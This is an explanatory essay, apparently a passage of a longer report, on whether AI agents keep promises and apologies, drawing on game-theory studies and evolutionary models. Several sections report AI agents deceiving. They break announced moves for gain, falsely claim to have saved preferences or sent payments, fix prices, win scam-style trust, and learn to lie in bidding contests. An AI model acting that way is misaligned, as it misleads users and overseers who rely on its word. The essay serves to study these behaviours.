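Twenty players agreed afterwards that they had also promised not to immobilise the robot, and 18 of them kept that promise even though the robot had broken its own first. Only about half of the other players never immobilised it. As with promises between people, it is unclear whether promising made players hold back or whether more cooperative people were more willing to promise.

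Compensation may repair trust better than words do after a moral offence. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated people's trust during a shared task. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing trust and people's stated willingness to work with the robot again. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

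People may hold a machine's defections against it less than its errors. In a study of repeated trust games, *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who is more trustworthy, AI or people?"), Tan, Li and Wu (2025) found that participants tolerated uncooperative behaviour better from an AI than from a person. Turel and Cui, however, found that people were less tolerant of bad advice when it came from an AI. Perhaps people expect an AI to be accurate but don't feel betrayed when it keeps the money. The trust games involved no apologies, so they don't show whether an apology would have made people more tolerant still.

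There is very little evidence on that question. Most studies concern errors in advice or service. For example, *Trust repair after failures in online health consultation services*, by Chen, Luo and Yin, tested 512 people's reactions to failures by AI doctors. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted in another paper that robot research had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to serve another. The robot in the shooting game broke a promise to get ahead of its opponent, but it did so only once, and players could not stop dealing with it. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), players apologise after defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and both then choose whether to cooperate in the next round, but both players are LLM agents.

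## Whether AI agents do what they promise or apologise for

OpenClaw ended its apology to Summer Yue with a promise that the same thing would not happen again. How far a person can rely on such a promise depends on the agent's follow-through, meaning whether its next action matches its promise or apology. Researchers have mostly measured follow-through in agents that deal with other agents or answer a single request. Their figures may not apply to an agent that has worked with one person for months, but they give a first idea of how well its promises and apologies predict what it will do.

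### Announcements that researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played for a single round in groups of three to five. Each model's prompt included the move it had publicly announced and the other players' announcements, and the model then chose its actual move. On average, the move differed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases.

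The researchers assigned these announcements rather than letting the models choose them, and used every possible combination so that all the models faced the same incentives to break them. A model therefore broke a promise only in the sense that it departed from a line in its prompt, and the same prompt told it to maximise its own payout.

A model that ignored its announcement and chose its moves at random would deviate half the time in the three games with two moves and five times in six in the three games with six moves, an average of 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly that rate. The overall rate was 56.6 per cent, which suggests that the announcements had some influence on the models, but not much.

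Only Qwen3-30B mostly kept to its announcements, deviating in 29.4 per cent of cases. But in one game it hardly ever changed its announced move, even when changing would have helped it and harmed nobody, so it may just have been repeating the number in the prompt.

In that game, players work on a joint project, and each earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group minus $2 times their own effort. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and another player has announced 1. If the model puts in 5, it loses $7. If it cuts its effort to 1, it earns $1 and nobody else is worse off. Few people would call that cheating, so Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by whom they helped and counted how often models made each kind when they had the chance.

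| Effect of breaking the announcement | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the agent without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the agent at the group's expense | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the agent | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

A player who promises to cooperate in the donation game and then defects gains at the partner's expense, so 38.4 per cent is the more relevant figure here. However, models differed widely. In a game about paying into a shared fund, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B deviated almost exactly as often as an agent that never contributed, while Qwen3-30B never deviated.

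The researchers also had another model rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, and many never mentioned the announcement. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have known it was breaking a promise without saying so. But the figures for GPT-5-mini are also consistent with it overlooking its announcement, since it behaved as though the announcement were not there.

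### Announcements that agents chose

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own announcements and play the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

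How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. In groups of its own copies, Claude kept every announcement in the joint-project game but broke 61.9 per cent in a game where somebody had to volunteer to take a loss for the group. Llama broke between 10.2 and 98.6 per cent, depending on the game. GPT-5.2, which cooperated reliably with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, broke 15.3 per cent of its announcements in the joint-project game and 96.7 per cent in a game where five diners split a restaurant bill.

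In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one is worth 5 and adds 2. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Someone who orders the expensive dish alone earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because a diner always earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but everyone earns less if all do so.

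The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. They did this in all ten rounds, even once they had no reason to believe one another. In the same game, the Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each.

Agents can also keep their word without cooperating. When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude agents, both began by announcing the cheap dish but ordering the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round, they announced and ordered the expensive dish. Their reported trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their earnings stayed at 2. Whether an agent keeps its word shows how predictable it is, but judging whether it will cooperate also requires looking at what it promises.

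A Llama agent playing with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned only 0.02, while they earned 2.62. These earnings imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude, while the others always ordered the expensive one. The researchers think Llama took the others' announcements as commitments, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. Llama earned even less when it spoke last, after hearing all four announcements, which supports this explanation. But Llama hardly treated its own announcements as binding, so the agents seem to differ in how far they believe other players.

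In the groups that broke the most announcements, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it usually announced what it planned to do, then changed its plan after hearing the others.

Agents kept their promises far more often in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). Two agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, played 30 rounds and sent each other free messages, while the computer reversed one move in ten. Agents told only to maximise their payoff broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, those told to be benevolent broke none, and those told to deceive broke 84 per cent.

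An instruction to maximise payoffs therefore doesn't always lead an agent to break its word. One likely reason is that an agent with a single partner can punish that partner without hurting anyone else, which makes lying less profitable than in a group of five. The benevolent agents stayed honest, but they can't have promised to cooperate very often, because they intended to do so in only about a third of rounds.

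### Promises with nothing behind them

An agent can break a promise because it had no means of keeping it. A chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow won't do so unless it has a scheduler or the person writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens, using 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other tasks that extend beyond a conversation.

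The first tests used four small models that anyone can download and run. When these models had no tools and no information about what they could do between messages, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed, with 37.2 per cent promising something the model could not do and 8.7 per cent claiming it had done something it had not. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 per cent of replies and never falsely claimed to have finished. It also judged all the replies, including its own. A check against human ratings suggests that it was somewhat too strict with the small models, but even with the most generous correction they failed in 31.5 per cent of replies.

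Many of the requests came from templates, but real commands that people had given to voice assistants produced failures in about a quarter of replies. Requests to remember something for next time were the worst category, with failures in 82 per cent of replies. A chatbot that forgets everything once the user closes the conversation makes a similar promise when it says "It won't happen again".

Giving the small models a memory tool helped, but in 10.4 per cent of replies they still claimed to have done something they had not, typically saving a preference. OpenClaw's claim to have saved Yue's rule is therefore worth checking against its memory file.

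Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models plainly what they could not do between messages cut failures from 45.9 to 25 per cent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to use the right tool or decline removed most failures, but models with a scheduler then refused requests they could have met about 9 percentage points more often. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones worked best and added few refusals, although rewriting only removes the false promise, and a user who asked for a reminder still does not get one.

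Agents also often fail to do what they promise when they have the means to do it. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 20 simulations in which agents, usually four per simulation, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents could email one another and transfer money or goods. The researchers could check 525 promises to send something against the simulator's records, and found that the agents had kept about 180 of them, or 34 per cent.

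This figure probably understates the agents' reliability, because the researchers counted offers as promises, and an agent has no reason to send goods that the other business turns down. Still, of these studies, this one most resembles ordinary work, where an agent makes a promise among hundreds of other tasks and nobody reminds it.

The agents kept 56.9 per cent of the promises they made in emails that also contained a falsehood, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices, compared with 31.5 per cent in harmless emails. The suspect emails contained only 58 promises, but all four models with enough promises in both kinds of email showed the same pattern. Perhaps an agent that is pushing for a deal has more to gain by doing its part. Either way, a partner can't assume that an agent that lies about one thing will break a promise about another.

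### When agents apologise

*From Apology to Action* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Each agent played with a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote an apology of up to 30 words if it did, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's answers, both chose a move for the next round. The researchers collected 8,640 records of these games.

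The agents tried to avoid penalty points. An agent that defected alone got none, while its partner got 10. If both cooperated, each got 2, and if both defected, each got 6. In two other versions of the game, each got 8 if both defected, and in the harsher of these, each got 5 if both cooperated.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral apologised almost every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected. When it knew only about the latest round, it apologised every time one player had exploited the other, whichever of them had done it, so its apologies did not show who was at fault.

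Claude sometimes apologised after both agents had cooperated, though only in the version where each agent still lost 5 points when both cooperated. In most of the games, the agents knew how an earlier round had ended and who had apologised for it. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both agents had apologised before, but only 23 per cent if it alone had. It seems to have been less willing to apologise when its partner had not apologised in return the last time. The evolutionary models do not include this effect, because each apology in them concerns only the latest defection.

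### What agents do next

The table shows how often each agent and its partner cooperated in the next round after the agent had apologised for defecting.

| | Agent, after exploiting its partner | Its partner | Agent, after both defected | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
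| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

Suppose Ann cooperates in the standard donation game with an agent that has exploited her and then apologised. If the agent follows through at these rates, on average she earns 0.98 with Gemini, 0.92 with GPT-5.5 and 0.46 with Claude, and loses 0.04 with Mistral. She would therefore be right to accept the apology from any of them except Mistral.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after practically every defection, so a partner who knew their record would learn nothing more from their apologies. Claude's apologies were more informative. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 41 per cent if it had not. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49 per cent) than if it had not (94 per cent).

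The agents' stated reasons were no better a guide to what followed. Claude and Mistral both often said they were apologising to repair trust. When they gave this reason after exploiting a partner, and knew about an earlier round, both sides cooperated in the next round about 74 per cent of the time with Claude and 23 per cent with Mistral.

Gemini nearly always cooperated after exploiting its partner, but the partner defected more than half the time. This resembles contrite tit-for-tat, where the offender accepts one round of retaliation. If the partner then returned to cooperation, the apology would have restored cooperation one round late. The researchers asked for only one further move, so it is unknown whether the partner would have done so.

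### Apologies with compensation

In 480 of the games, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. These are the results for the 30 games per model in which the agent had exploited its partner.

| | Paid compensation | Average payment | Agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
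| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 5 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The last column depends on both whether the agent cooperated after paying and whether its partner forgave it. Mistral does worst in that column mainly because its partner would not forgive. It cooperated after 60 per cent of its payments, compared with only 36 per cent for Claude. Across all the games with compensation, a Mistral agent that had just been exploited defected 59 times out of 60, whatever its partner offered, while a GPT-5.5 agent in the same position defected only twice in 60 games.

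Gemini's games provide the best hint that compensation can win back a partner. When Gemini paid, its partner always cooperated. In 22 games it apologised without paying, and although it cooperated after every one of those apologies, its partner did so only four times. Gemini's payments averaged 5 points, the amount that turns penalties of 0 and 10 into 5 each, and in one game it wrote that it was sharing the penalty equally. A partner that is no longer behind has less reason to retaliate. But Gemini chose when to pay, so the games in which it paid may have differed in some other way.

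Both sides cooperated after nine of Claude's 16 unpaid apologies, compared with three of its 14 paid ones. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that an agent that pays is more sincere.

These payments changed no real payoff, so they could not make cheating less profitable, as compensation does in the evolutionary models. The agents saw the adjusted penalties before their next move, but the experiment then ended and nothing depended on the penalties. If the payments had been real, the average of 3.5 would have been more than an exploiter gained in two of the three versions of the game, and so above the models' minimum cost of an apology.

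Two other features of the design limit how far the results apply to dealings with people. The researchers supplied the past outcomes, so the agents apologised for defections they had not chosen. An agent that has chosen to exploit someone may be more likely to do it again. Every agent also faced a copy of itself, so the partners' responses show whether Mistral forgives another Mistral agent. A person might be much more forgiving, or might exploit an agent that always returns to cooperation.

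### Error, misreading or strategy

An agent may break a promise by mistake, because it misunderstands the situation, or deliberately to gain something. The most direct evidence of deliberate promise-breaking comes from the private plans in *When Agents Lie*, where agents often wrote down one move and announced another. However, the prompt encouraged this by instructing them to maximise their outcome and to state separately what they planned to do and what they would say. The plans show that these models can plan to deceive, but not how often they would without such a prompt.

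Private reasoning that shows no sign of deception, however, is poor evidence of good faith. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told Gemma agents to deceive, but the agents' private reasoning did not reveal this, and a program using the words alone could predict no better than chance whether an agent meant to keep its promise. Another program predicted this perfectly from the model's internal activity. But the researchers recorded that activity just as the model was stating its move, so the program may have detected only the move and not a plan to deceive.

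The vending businesses show how hard it is to tell mistakes from lies. Li and colleagues found 137 false claims about payments, such as a claim to have already sent money. Every agent could have checked its bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases it had done so within the past simulated day. The researchers' main judge found no confirmed intent to make a false factual claim in the reasoning summaries it examined, but it did confirm intent in 33 of the 87 it examined for other kinds of misconduct, mostly price-fixing. Carelessness looks like the better explanation for most of the false claims, although the summaries leave out much of the models' reasoning.

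In the games with compensation, Claude apologised 13 times when it had done nothing wrong, and both agents defected after all 13 apologies. The best explanation seems to be that Claude confused the options to cooperate and defect, then did what it said it would. In some of these games, it had proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the option to defect. An agent trying to cheat would have no reason to propose this, because it gains only if its partner chooses Option B.

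Mistral made a similar proposal in all 30 games in which its partner had exploited it. It apologised, wrote that it regretted its choice, urged both sides to choose Option A (defection) and then chose it. Mistral had cooperated in the previous round so, taken literally, it regretted cooperating and stopped. It is harder to rule out that Mistral was acting strategically here, because it did not always mislabel the options. After exploiting its partner, it urged both sides to choose Option B (cooperation) in 60 per cent of games. In both situations it tended to recommend whatever its partner had just played, so it could also have simply been imitating its partner.

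Ann can lose as much by forgiving an agent that misreads the game as by forgiving one that cheats. Mistakes in the evolutionary models are random, so when α is 0.1, an honest partner who apologises for a slip cooperates in the next round nine times in ten. A language model that has confused two options is likely to confuse them again when given the same description. It will then defect and apologise round after round, as a fake apologiser does.

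## What happens when machines can copy the signals at no cost

To decide whether to forgive, Ann needs to know how many of her partners keep defecting and apologising, and whether anything stops their number from growing. Machines make both harder to judge. In the secret handshake models, a signal works until some player happens to copy it, but a language model has learned how honest people apologise before its first interaction. If a company finds wording that wins forgiveness, it can then use it in millions of conversations at almost no cost.

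### How many fake apologies Ann can afford

Suppose a number of partners have just defected against Ann and apologised. A share q of them will always defect and apologise again, paying her γ each time. The rest made a mistake and will cooperate from now on. Ann can't tell the two kinds apart. She can forgive them, which means cooperating in the next round, or walk away and earn 0. If she forgives, she earns b − c from an honest partner and γ − c from a fake. Forgiving is better than walking away if

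$$(1-q)(b-c) + q(\gamma - c) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \frac{b-c}{b-\gamma}.$$

With b = 2 and c = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Apology payment γ | Forgiving pays if the share of fakes is below | A fake earns per round from a forgiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

An honest partner earns 1 per round from a player who forgives. When apologies are free, a fake who apologises but keeps defecting earns 2, so in an evolutionary model fakes spread until forgiving is no longer beneficial. Fakes lose this advantage and stop spreading when the cost of apologising (γ) equals the cost of cooperating (c), which is roughly the minimum that the models of apology require.

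Even a small share of fakes among all partners can push q past the limit of one half for free apologies, because q is the share of fakes among partners who have just defected, and fakes defect far more often than honest partners do. Say that 10 of Ann's 100 partners are fakes and that the other 90 defect by mistake in one round out of ten. In a typical round, all 10 fakes and 9 honest partners defect and apologise, so more than half of the apologies are fake.

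Ann can do better by forgiving each partner only once. If ten more rounds lie ahead and she leaves at the next defection, she risks losing 1 for the chance to gain 10. Assuming honest partners make no further mistakes, forgiving is worthwhile unless more than ten in eleven apologies are fake. But she has to recognise partners she has already forgiven, because an agent that can return under a new name will have its first apology accepted every time.

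### Where the cost has to fall

In the evolutionary models, an apology payment protects the victim and also makes cheating less common, because players copy the strategies that earn more. With an AI agent, one effect can occur without the other. Suppose a company refunds Ann 1 whenever its agent breaks a promise, but takes the money from a marketing budget that nobody compares with the agent's performance. Ann is as well protected as in the last row of the table, but the company has no reason to change the agent. A penalty during training could instead make broken promises rarer without giving Ann anything.

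A cost therefore keeps an agent's signals honest only if it affects which behaviour spreads. This is an inference from the models, not an experimental result. The cost could reduce the developer's revenue, and a company is likely to change or withdraw an agent that loses it money. It could fall on the agent's user, who might then switch to another agent. Or it could reduce the agent's reward in training, since training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. In each case, the cost matters only to the extent that someone imposes it, just as the effect of compensation depends on the probability that it is enforced.

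Training can reward the words of an apology alone. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest studying training on human feedback as a form of cultural selection on AI. If people rate an apology as soon as they read it, the rating cannot reflect what the agent does next, so this selection favours apologies that read well. *From Apology to Action* cites research suggesting that models often apologise superficially to satisfy a user's immediate feedback without changing anything else.

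Points in a prompt, like the penalties in the games with compensation, may not affect selection at all. But stakes described in a prompt can still change what a model does in that conversation. *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022) reports that an early model, Davinci, trusted the experimenter in 103 of 110 trials when the incentives were real and in 26 of 110 when they were hypothetical. In a second experiment the figures were 77 and 45. An agent that responds to incentives like this might keep a promise to avoid a penalty, as a player who works out the payoffs would. But Ann would be relying on how one model responds to one prompt, and GPT-5-mini seemed to overlook even its own announcements.

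### Helping everyone or only those who cooperate

Several models simulate how people would adapt if machines with fixed behaviour joined their population. The simulated people copy successful behaviour, as in the models of commitment and apology.

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of AI agent in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Samaritan agents cooperate with everyone, while discriminating agents cooperate only with people who cooperate. In the main model, discriminating agents read people's intentions perfectly. Neither kind makes promises or apologises.

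Discriminating agents can make cooperation worthwhile. A person who cooperates earns b − c from each of them, while a defector earns nothing. Among other people, however, cooperating always earns c less than defecting. If a share a of the population consists of discriminating agents, cooperating pays when

$$a\,b > c,$$

which means that they must make up more than half of the population when b is 2 and c is 1.

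Samaritans never make cooperation worthwhile, because a defector exploits them along with everyone else. They work only as role models. At β = 0.1, the value in the 2013 commitment model, a defector who compares itself with a Samaritan copies it about 47.5 per cent of the time even though the Samaritan earns 1 less. Samaritans never copy defectors in return, so cooperation gradually builds up. For a very large population, the study's equations imply that everyone ends up cooperating once the share of Samaritans exceeds

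$$1 - e^{-\beta c}.$$

That is about 10 per cent at β = 0.1, but 63 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. Discriminating agents need just over half in every case. In Booker and colleagues' simulations with 100 people, Samaritans also did better when earnings had little influence on whom people copied, while discriminating agents did better when that influence was strong.

The result for Samaritans depends on people imitating machines, but most Americans in the trust game exploited an AI that had trusted them. If people learn from a Samaritan only that they can exploit it, adding more Samaritans only gives people more agents to exploit.

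### Machines that copy what people do

Hintze and Adami (2024) reached a similar conclusion for groups in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. In a public goods game, each of five players puts 1 into a shared pot or keeps it. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all five, including those who contributed nothing. Each contributor gets back r/5 from their own contribution, so a player loses by contributing if r is below 5, although the group as a whole gains whenever r is above 1.

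Replacing some of the players with agents that always contributed made the pot larger, but each remaining player still got back only r/5 of what they put in. When players could decide how the agents behaved, they made the agents contribute but kept their own money.

Only agents that copied the player changed the outcome. If a share ρ of a player's four partners copy whatever that player does, contributing adds 1 + 4ρ to the pot instead of 1. Contributing then pays if

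$$r \ge \frac{5}{1 + 4\rho}.$$

When half of the partners copy, r only has to be 1.67. Both these agents and the discriminating ones work because a person's own choice determines whether the machine cooperates.

The simulated agents copied the player within the same round and without error. A real agent would have to rely on past behaviour or a prediction, and could get it wrong. The agents' contributions also reduced nobody's score in the model, but in practice someone would have to supply the money.

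The study later appeared in *npj Complexity*. Kish (2026) announced it in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, with a subtitle about AI agents that "override natural human greed", but the study had no human participants. The results show how selection affects players who copy success, and the game had no promises or apologies to persuade them.

### Strict partners and generous ones

Someone who receives a free apology can be generous and accept it, or strict and refuse it. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out apologies, but its model of fairness suggests when generosity and strictness might each improve other people's behaviour. In the model, a proposer offers a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Strict receivers refuse the low offer and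 others accept it.

A proposer who makes the low offer keeps 0.9 if the receiver accepts, compared with 0.5 for the fair offer. Low offers therefore earn less on average than fair ones once more than four in nine receivers are strict and reject them. Generous proposers do not give receivers a similar reason to be strict, because a receiver who would accept anything does at least as well with them as a strict one does.

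In simulations with 100 people in each role, one strict AI receiver was enough to make both groups almost entirely fair when earnings had little influence on imitation. When earnings had a very strong influence, it took about 58, and AI proposers who always offered half had no effect. AI proposers who offered half only to strict receivers did better than either, because they gave people a reason to become strict.

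If the same holds for apologies, a few partners who refuse those that take little to make might encourage honesty more than many who accept every apology. But refusing an unfair offer is simpler than refusing an apology. The receiver of an offer can see how much money is involved, while Ann has to decide without knowing whether the apology is false, and she may turn away someone who made an honest mistake.

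### Truth-tellers can make lying pay

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) does include messages in its model. Its 900 players are deceivers, truth-tellers who believe others, or investigators who tell the truth and also check what others say. The payoffs measure each player's advantage over the other. In the main simulations with AI agents, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator because it avoids the work of checking. Since each type beats one of the others and loses to the third, the population tends to cycle among the three.

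The researchers then added AI agents that never changed their behaviour. The table shows the share of AI agents at which the effect was strongest and what the remaining players did.

| Who meets whom | AI truth-tellers | AI investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of neighbours | 13% AI: 85% of the others deceived | 29% AI: 66% of the others told the truth |
| Scale-free network | 2% AI: 89% deceived | 1% AI: 74% told the truth |
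| Everyone meets everyone | 30% AI: 70% deceived | 20% AI: 80% told the truth |

AI truth-tellers made deception more common because they kept telling the truth however long deceivers exploited them. A human truth-teller who loses out eventually switches to another strategy, which leaves deceivers with fewer victims. AI investigators reduced deception and allowed the other players to tell the truth without checking anything themselves. Adding AI agents beyond the levels in the table weakened both effects.

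This is a warning about building agents that are honest but believe everything. It is less informative about promises and apologies, because a deceptive message in the model is just a move with a fixed payoff. Players cannot promise anything, and they cannot apologise and continue after an investigator catches them.

The model also shows why too few people may check, since players who leave the checking to investigators do better than the investigators. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar problem with relying on AI, where delegating without checking can suit each person but leave everyone with lower standards of knowledge.

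### When one company owns many agents

The models of commitment and apology treat all players alike, and the mixed-population models, which do include machines, leave out promises and apologies. A model that combined the two would also need to account for who owns the machines. Han and colleagues point out in their review that existing models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them and coordinate what they do.

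In the evolutionary models, faking starts with a single player and often dies out before it can spread. A software update could make every copy of an agent start faking on the same day. If all of Ann's partners had been honest and 60 per cent of them ran on that agent, the share of fakes could jump from zero to 60 per cent, which is above the limit for free apologies, before she had any reason to be more careful. The company could undo the change just as quickly if it had a reason to.

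### A week of faked friendship

Writing to someone every day for weeks takes time, which is one reason to think the writer cares about them. Machines make this kind of effort much easier to fake. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects romance scams, in which criminals build a close relationship by text before persuading the victim to make a fake investment.

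In one experiment, researchers told 22 people they would chat with two partners over seven days. One partner was a person and the other an LLM agent, but participants believed both were people. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' methods, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent (roughly ten people) did so for the LLM, compared with 18 per cent (roughly four) for the person. Participants also reported trusting the LLM more and sent it most of their messages.

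The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time. Participants readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". These excuses may have made the agent seem more human, since people expect a computer to remember a name.

The study probably overstates the LLM's advantage over real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who, as the researchers note, lacked the experience of real operators. The LLM and the human partners also recommended different apps, and participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Nobody compared the excuse with saying nothing, so it is unclear how much the apology itself helped.

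Even so, a machine slowly gained people's trust at least as well as trained people did. Former scam workers said in interviews that the forced labour of trafficked workers was cheaper than paying for access to a model, which suggests that price still held back full automation. If models become cheaper, weeks of friendly messages will be even weaker evidence that the sender cares.

### Agents that learned to deceive

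The scam study shows that a machine can fake trustworthiness when designed to. Competition might also lead agents to deceive when no one designed them to. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in 50 bidding contests. In each, two agents with different strengths and weaknesses competed for a contract. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what they said about themselves. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

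After one revision, all six models won more often and made deceptive claims in a larger share of their turns, even when nobody had given them permission to deceive. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

Even before any revision, however, each model made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of its sessions. The agents also became better at bidding in general, so the extra deception may not explain all of the extra wins.

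Ying and colleagues also told some agents to look for honest ways to win. Gemini won every contest in this group while using deception in only about 40 per cent of its turns. But the same agents made about 5.3 false claims per session, compared with 3.7 for agents that had revised their instructions freely. Because they made more false claims in fewer turns, they are a poor example of honesty winning.

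The study's design cannot establish its claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and honest and deceptive agents did not compete in a population over many generations, so the study did not test whether a few honest agents could spread among deceivers. The experiment does show how agents adapt when lying helps them win and has no later consequences. The client never discovered whether the winner could do the work, and nobody left a bad review or asked for a refund.

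GPT-4o also judged which claims were deceptive. The researchers found that its judgements agreed closely with people's, but that does not show that human clients would have chosen the same winners, since a cautious client might have asked for references.

### Why copied words may do less damage

Machines could also make trust easier, because many copies of the same agent behave in similar ways. If 200 people record whether an agent kept its promises after apologising, a new user can learn something about their own copy before dealing with it. A person's record with others is less informative, since they may value one relationship and not another. The similarity between copies also makes it harder for a company to pass off a persistent fault as an isolated failure in one copy.

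But consistency helps Ann only if the record comes from situations like hers. GPT-5.2 did what it announced in most cases in one game and broke nearly all of its announcements in another. An update can also make an old record misleading. An agent that reliably cheats is also consistent, though Ann can at least learn to avoid it.

People might also adapt by ignoring words that anyone can copy. How much they lose by doing so depends on how many partners are cheats. The table covers 100 partners who have just defected and assumes, as in the earlier example, that something deters four in five cheats from apologising while everyone who made a mistake apologises. It shows Ann's total earnings from the next round if she forgives only those who apologise, and what she can earn once every cheat apologises too.

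| Cheats among the 100 | Most cheats don't apologise | Every cheat apologises |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | 40 by forgiving everyone |
| 60 | 28 | 0 by walking away |

With 30 cheats, Ann can no longer learn anything from an apology, but forgiving is still worthwhile because most of her partners are honest. With 60, she does better to stop cooperating, and 40 honest partners lose the chance to continue. Ignoring apologies protects Ann from fake ones but doesn't help her identify which partners deserve another chance.

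It is not clear that people learn to ignore words. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is now widely used. The study cites the view that a signal seems costly when it is hard to fake, when others can verify it, or when the sender gives something up, and argues that AI may weaken all three in written messages. In the scam study, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified the machine, but only after the researchers told them that one of their partners was an LLM.

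People seem to learn faster when they can connect the words to what follows, as Uber's riders could when their trips kept going wrong despite repeated apologies. Someone reading a well-written apology from a new partner has no such experience.

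## Ways to make a machine's word cost something

If Ann can't tell an honest agent from a cheat by what it says, she can still ask what the agent, or the company behind it, would lose by breaking a promise. That depends on who would bear the loss and who would check whether the agent had kept it.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which mechanisms get LLM agents to cooperate with one another. The researchers used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game in which players pay into a shared fund, and a game in which two sellers each gain by undercutting the other. Without any mechanism, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers left cheap talk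 out of the comparison because defecting still earns more whatever the players tell each other.

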